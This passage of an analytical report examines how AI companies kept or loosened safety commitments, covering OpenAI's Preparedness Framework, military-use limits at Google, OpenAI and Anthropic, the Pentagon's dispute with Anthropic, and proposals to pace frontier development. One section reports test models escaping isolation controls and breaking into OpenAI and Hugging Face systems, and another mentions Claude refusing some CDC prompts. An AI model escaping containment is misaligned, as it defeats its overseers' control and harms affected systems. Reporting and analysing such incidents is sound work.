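Automation can save a great deal of time, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. Version 2 of the framework makes automated tests the norm because OpenAI now releases models more often, and it reserves slower expert investigations for cases that need more evidence. But it sets no minimum testing time. The companies had no shared rule on testing time that a rival could have broken first, so the change looks like a result of ordinary competitive pressure on a part of the process for which OpenAI had set no rule.

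### Stronger safeguards at the High threshold

OpenAI kept its main promise about biological weapons. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it announced more testing, stronger safeguards and work with outside experts. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological capability. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon, but couldn't rule it out. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring of conversations about biology, and bans for users who tried to misuse the system.

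OpenAI introduced its stronger biological safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated its own ASL-3 safeguards. Elon Musk's company xAI did less, releasing its Grok 4 model that same month without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Under strict reciprocity, OpenAI would have loosened its own safeguards somewhat in response, but nobody had yet confirmed that Grok 4 was dangerous enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI also lost few customers by filtering questions about dangerous biology.

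OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as meeting its High threshold for cybersecurity in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behavior that the framework required. OpenAI replied that it had to include these protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

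The watchdog's reading is closer to the text. Once a model reaches High, the framework requires the protections for large-scale internal use. It mentions long-range autonomy only when describing the risk. OpenAI did not claim that a rival's conduct justified its narrower reading.

The dispute also had a legal side, because California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. The new framework's part on accepting risk makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, which could make the competitor clause harder to use.

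### The first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

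OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It also extended its monitoring to all such training and testing with tools for its more capable models. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being watched.

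Astra, a model under development that had no part in the breach, then came close to the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this slowdown as required by the framework.

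OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach, Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra in September (*Safety overview*) and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

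OpenAI came at least close to keeping its promise to halt development, but whether it fully did so depends on how one reads the promise. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI usually treats a model as past a threshold when it can't rule that out, so the halt should have applied from 7 August. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter safeguards that same day.

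OpenAI handled the framework itself less well. In Version 2, it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the company promised to "evolve" the framework, but two weeks later it rated Astra by the 2025 thresholds. Its safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November did not include a new version, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Version 2 therefore still appears to be in force.

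The company also reorganized the staff who apply the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate risks. This might bring more expertise to each decision, or it might leave nobody with a full view of the risks.

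OpenAI slowed down in August without any promise that its rivals would do the same, so reciprocity does not explain the decision. It also did not use the competitor clause to avoid the delay. Self-interest explains much of the decision, because another break-in could have harmed customers and led to lawsuits and action by regulators. The company's beliefs about winning also favored slowing down, since better safeguards allowed it to release Astra and stay at the frontier. Only 25 days passed between the first warning about Astra and the decision that it was safe enough to release.

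OpenAI also looks to others to slow frontier AI development as a whole. In its October 2026 policy paper, it called for collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them.

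## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to decide what the US military may do with their AI. All three dealt with the same customer, the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. A company that refused the department's terms could expect a rival to take its place.

### Google and Project Maven

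In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google joined that year, but most of its staff learned about the contract from the press in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

Google said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The protesters answered that the military could easily use the results to choose targets. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. According to press accounts of the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

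Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. The company promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google gave up little money by leaving Maven. Greene valued the contract at $9 million. Leaked emails showed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, which was still only about 0.2 percent of its parent company's 2017 revenue. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The missing certifications suggest that it might have lost the competition anyway.

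Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the competition and publicly defended working for the military. Google's pledge was therefore not restraint in the strict sense, because its main cloud rivals had not accepted the same rule and showed no sign of doing so. The pledge still lasted more than six years, perhaps because it allowed Google to do plenty of defense work. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a later Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total.

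### OpenAI narrows its ban

OpenAI's rule was once broader than Google's. Its usage policy prohibited all "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when OpenAI removed those words. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's products to harm people, such as by developing weapons.

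OpenAI told The Intercept that it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer and easier to remember, according to The Decoder. Its spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. According to Army Technology, OpenAI also pointed to its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said the old wording had not made clear whether such projects were allowed.

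The DARPA work makes this explanation believable, but if OpenAI's only aim was to allow defensive software, it could have written an exception for it. Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open the lucrative defense market to OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

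No rival had broken a similar ban before OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, so reciprocity does not explain the change. But it was only a minor first break, because it brought OpenAI close to Google's position since 2018, which allowed military work but excluded weapons.

### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of prohibited uses, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post by citing a global competition for leadership in AI and AI's development into a general-purpose technology. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and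 respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

Hassabis's position had changed greatly since 2014, when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. A lasting dislike of military work within DeepMind therefore can't explain what Google did in 2025.

The post did not cite any rival's conduct, although OpenAI and Anthropic were by then doing defense work. Its main argument, that democracies were competing with their opponents, was already familiar in 2018, when the Pentagon used it to defend Maven. Google's competitive position had changed more than the argument had. In 2018 the company was widely seen as the leader in AI research, but by 2025 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI's products.

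### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

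The best account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied on emails and sworn statements from both sides. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

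Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

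Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, however well the technology worked.

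In February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing over uses that neither wanted.

They disagreed, however, about what the law allows. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably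 dislike having to make such a call during an operation.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited anyone doing business with the military from dealing with Anthropic at all.

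Hegseth's formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater".

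Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and that one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These claims come from a company seeking a court order. The government answered that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin attributed the rise to the preliminary injunction, which had blocked the penalties from 26 March.

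The government still wanted to use Claude after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day of the deadline. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the Pentagon use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI also announced limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists them as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

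OpenAI's first two limits are almost the same as Anthropic's, but its contract secures them differently. OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change of policy could weaken it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law or policy was. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

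OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs its models in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and adds its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut it down.

This makes the Pentagon's complaint about a supplier's veto harder to understand. A company that runs the safeguards itself has more practical power to interrupt an operation than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon may have cared more about the principle, or about Anthropic's public criticism, than about technical control.

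OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more protections than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk. A company trying only to profit from a rival's trouble would be unlikely to take either position, though both also made the deal look better to OpenAI's own staff and customers.

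### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and that the designation rested mainly on a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced it. The government had also stopped relying on its original claim that Anthropic could access and disable Claude during an operation. Lin agreed with Amodei that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

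Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. The objection appeared in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration.

A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

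The majority's worry has some basis, because a model's training can make it refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. But the Pentagon uses a separate version and tests each model before deploying it, so it has a good chance of finding such refusals in advance. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause also would not have changed Claude's training, which is the source of the risk.

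The two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded from government work. After similar split decisions in April, MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

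### Comparing the decisions

| Company and date | Limit at the time | Cost of keeping or adopting it | What rivals had accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | None in writing | Maven, perhaps $250 million a year in time | Amazon and Microsoft made no similar pledge | Left Maven and excluded weapons and some surveillance |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No military use | Most defense work | Google did military work other than weapons | Kept only the ban on weapons and other harm |
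| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or abusive surveillance | Some defense work; no public estimate | OpenAI and Anthropic did defense work with limits | Removed the limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare | Up to $200 million over two years, then billions in threatened penalties | Other vendors had not objected, according to Hegseth | Refused to remove the limits |
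| OpenAI, February 2026 | Similar aims to Anthropic's | A classified contract and the risk of similar penalties | Anthropic had refused | Accepted "all lawful purposes" with its own safeguards |

Dependence on government money explains little of this. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, less than 1 percent of the annualized revenue it reported that February. Maven was an even smaller share of Google's revenue. The companies that loosened their rules did not depend on defense contracts either, though they may have hoped for larger ones.

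Staff pressure best explains Google's decision in 2018, since the company had no written rule against such work until employees protested. Their influence did not last. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after protests over a cloud contract with Israel, and the next year it dropped the pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 100 Google employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's on military use of its Gemini models. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

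Reputation probably made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and giving in publicly would have embarrassed a company that sells itself on safety. But Anthropic could not have counted on that public response, and the threat was large. Even a one in ten chance of losing $2 billion in revenue would have meant an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the whole agreement was worth. A realist would have predicted that Anthropic would give way, unless it expected the courts to block the penalties.

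The cultural theory does not clearly predict the refusal either. Anthropic believed that it had to stay near the frontier and that AI should help democracies defeat autocracies. Both beliefs favored working with the military, and the two limits did not conflict with either belief until Hegseth threatened the company's wider business. A company guided only by its beliefs about how to win might well have signed then. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is a statement about values, which Legro deliberately separates from beliefs about how to win.

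Anthropic kept its military limits but withdrew its promise to pause that same week. The likelier reason is that the two rules affected its work at the frontier differently. A pause would have stopped that work directly, whereas the military limits threatened it only through penalties that Anthropic could challenge in court. A defender of the theory could answer that Anthropic expects to win partly through a reputation for keeping its limits, which attracts staff and customers, but by that argument it should also have kept its promise to pause.

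Refusing also did not stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of Maven after Google left, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was punished. A customer with several suppliers needs only one to agree. If four companies each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 41 percent of the time.

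## Promises that many AI companies made together

Shared promises are one way to keep a customer from turning to another supplier. Governments arranged two sets of these promises from AI companies, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2026 some of the companies' leaders proposed that the industry slow down together.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

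The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises took effect immediately and would last until laws covered the same issues. They required little restraint, because a company had to test a model but could still release it if the tests went badly.

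In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company only on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

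The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37, and Apple came last with 13.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. The method also scored promises inconsistently when they did not apply to a company. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling, which accounted for four of Palantir's eleven points, but companies with few or no models of their own could still score zero for protecting model weights.

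Even so, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, none met all three indicators, and the average score was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes average 17.) By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises its products. Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces.

A company could also score highly despite a serious lapse. OpenAI ranked first for a period that included the end of its Superalignment team, although it lost the point for empowering its safety teams. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023.

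### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), none of which had made the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

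That promise was restraint in the strict sense because it made no exception for careless rivals. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. Exceptions for rivals' conduct appeared in the companies' own frameworks, beginning with an exception that Anthropic broadened five months after Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records what nine companies had done by 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the grades without setting fixed weights for the indicators.

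| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Index grade for frameworks | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Signed, none published | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- | D- |
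| xAI | Did not sign | Published | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, none published | F | F |

The panel was strict, and a more lenient one might have given higher grades throughout. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panelists share its worries. The ranking is more reliable than the grades, since Wang and colleagues used a very different method and put the same four companies in nearly the same order.

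The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. All four had signed the shared promise in Seoul, but it did not stop them from loosening the individual pledges meant to implement it.

### Late and missing documents

Z.ai and Mistral had still not published frameworks sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable complaint about the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

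xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months and published one on 20 August. The index's reviewers found that nothing in xAI's procedures linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time.

Google published its framework on time but was late with a safety report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety information about three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But a company that calls a widely available model experimental can delay its safety report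 until customers are already using the model.

Meta also published its framework on time, but critics said the safety information released with its Llama 4 models in April 2025 was thin. In a later version of the framework, Meta promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave. It had not done so for its Muse Spark model when the index closed, although the index lists most of the framework's policies and safeguards as in operation.

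OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. Like Google's, this explanation depended on a definition that the company controlled. Neither company blamed a rival's conduct, so competitor clauses do not explain these gaps.

### What has become law

Several of the voluntary promises are now legal duties in the European Union. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Companies may choose to sign an official code of practice that sets out how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined but still has to obey the Act.

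California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. These duties filled a gap, since OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

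The promise to hold back a dangerous model has been harder to turn into law. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, and a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. European regulators have more power, since they can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Neither SB 53 nor the European law limits how fast companies may develop AI.

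### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, no company offered to go first. A pause would require well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

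On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer and blogger Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

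The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request would not bind any company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately. They also hoped the government would help develop methods of checking compliance.

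Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by breaking a limit even when everyone else keeps it, so T is larger than R in the model of repeated dealings. The signatories described a milder problem, in which companies would like to slow down but fear being the only one to do so. Anthropic claims to have this preference. On the figures used earlier, it would need a 50 to 75 percent chance that its rivals would hold back in order to hold back itself. If there are three rivals and they decide independently, each would have to be 79 to 91 percent likely to hold back.

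Good verification could provide that much confidence. But if even one important company preferred to race while the others waited, that company would also need to face a penalty.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September, proposed a plan that relies heavily on verification. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, and he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

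- Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
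- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step exposes its work to outsiders but does not by itself slow development. The other two would, and both depend on other parties. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

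*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Such support requires little sacrifice. Musk had also signed, in March 2023, a call for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI the same year.

Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company has something to gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current position. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leader to decide how fast development should go.

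### The November proposal for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, set out what a federal law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

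The clearest limit on speed is the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators could check this by watching which models the research staff use. But the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, regulators would need to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

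*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions. States should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies that asked for them. The objection has some force for testing and embedded evaluators, which would cost a small company more relative to its size. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would hold back whichever company had the best new model and give its rivals time to catch up.

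Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the plan is too weak. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and a serious attempt at a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

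### Antitrust law

Britain and Germany could legally promise each other restraint in 1939, but American companies have less freedom to do so because antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A private agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit supply. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

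On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. The claim looks weak on the public facts, because competitors may reach similar decisions independently and executives who praise an essay have not obviously agreed to anything. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to stop their companies from comparing training schedules with rivals.

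American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation, even when the legislation would reduce competition. The July letter and the November proposal therefore carry less legal risk than a private agreement would. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for discussions of security or testing methods, but a shared limit on the speed of development would probably need a law.

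### Has any company slowed down alone?

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic did so in November, both without a promise from rivals. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

Some other delays in 2026 were not voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed it.

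The voluntary delays were also small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland estimated their effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while Lifland's figures are medians for two earlier milestones.

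| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate | No estimate |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait, proposed for law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

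The six-week delay has so little effect because a company's other research continues. Similarly, Gould and Bostock say the waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the training delay, and the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. They are also based on the waits lasting throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment. Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

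## What predicts which AI commitments last

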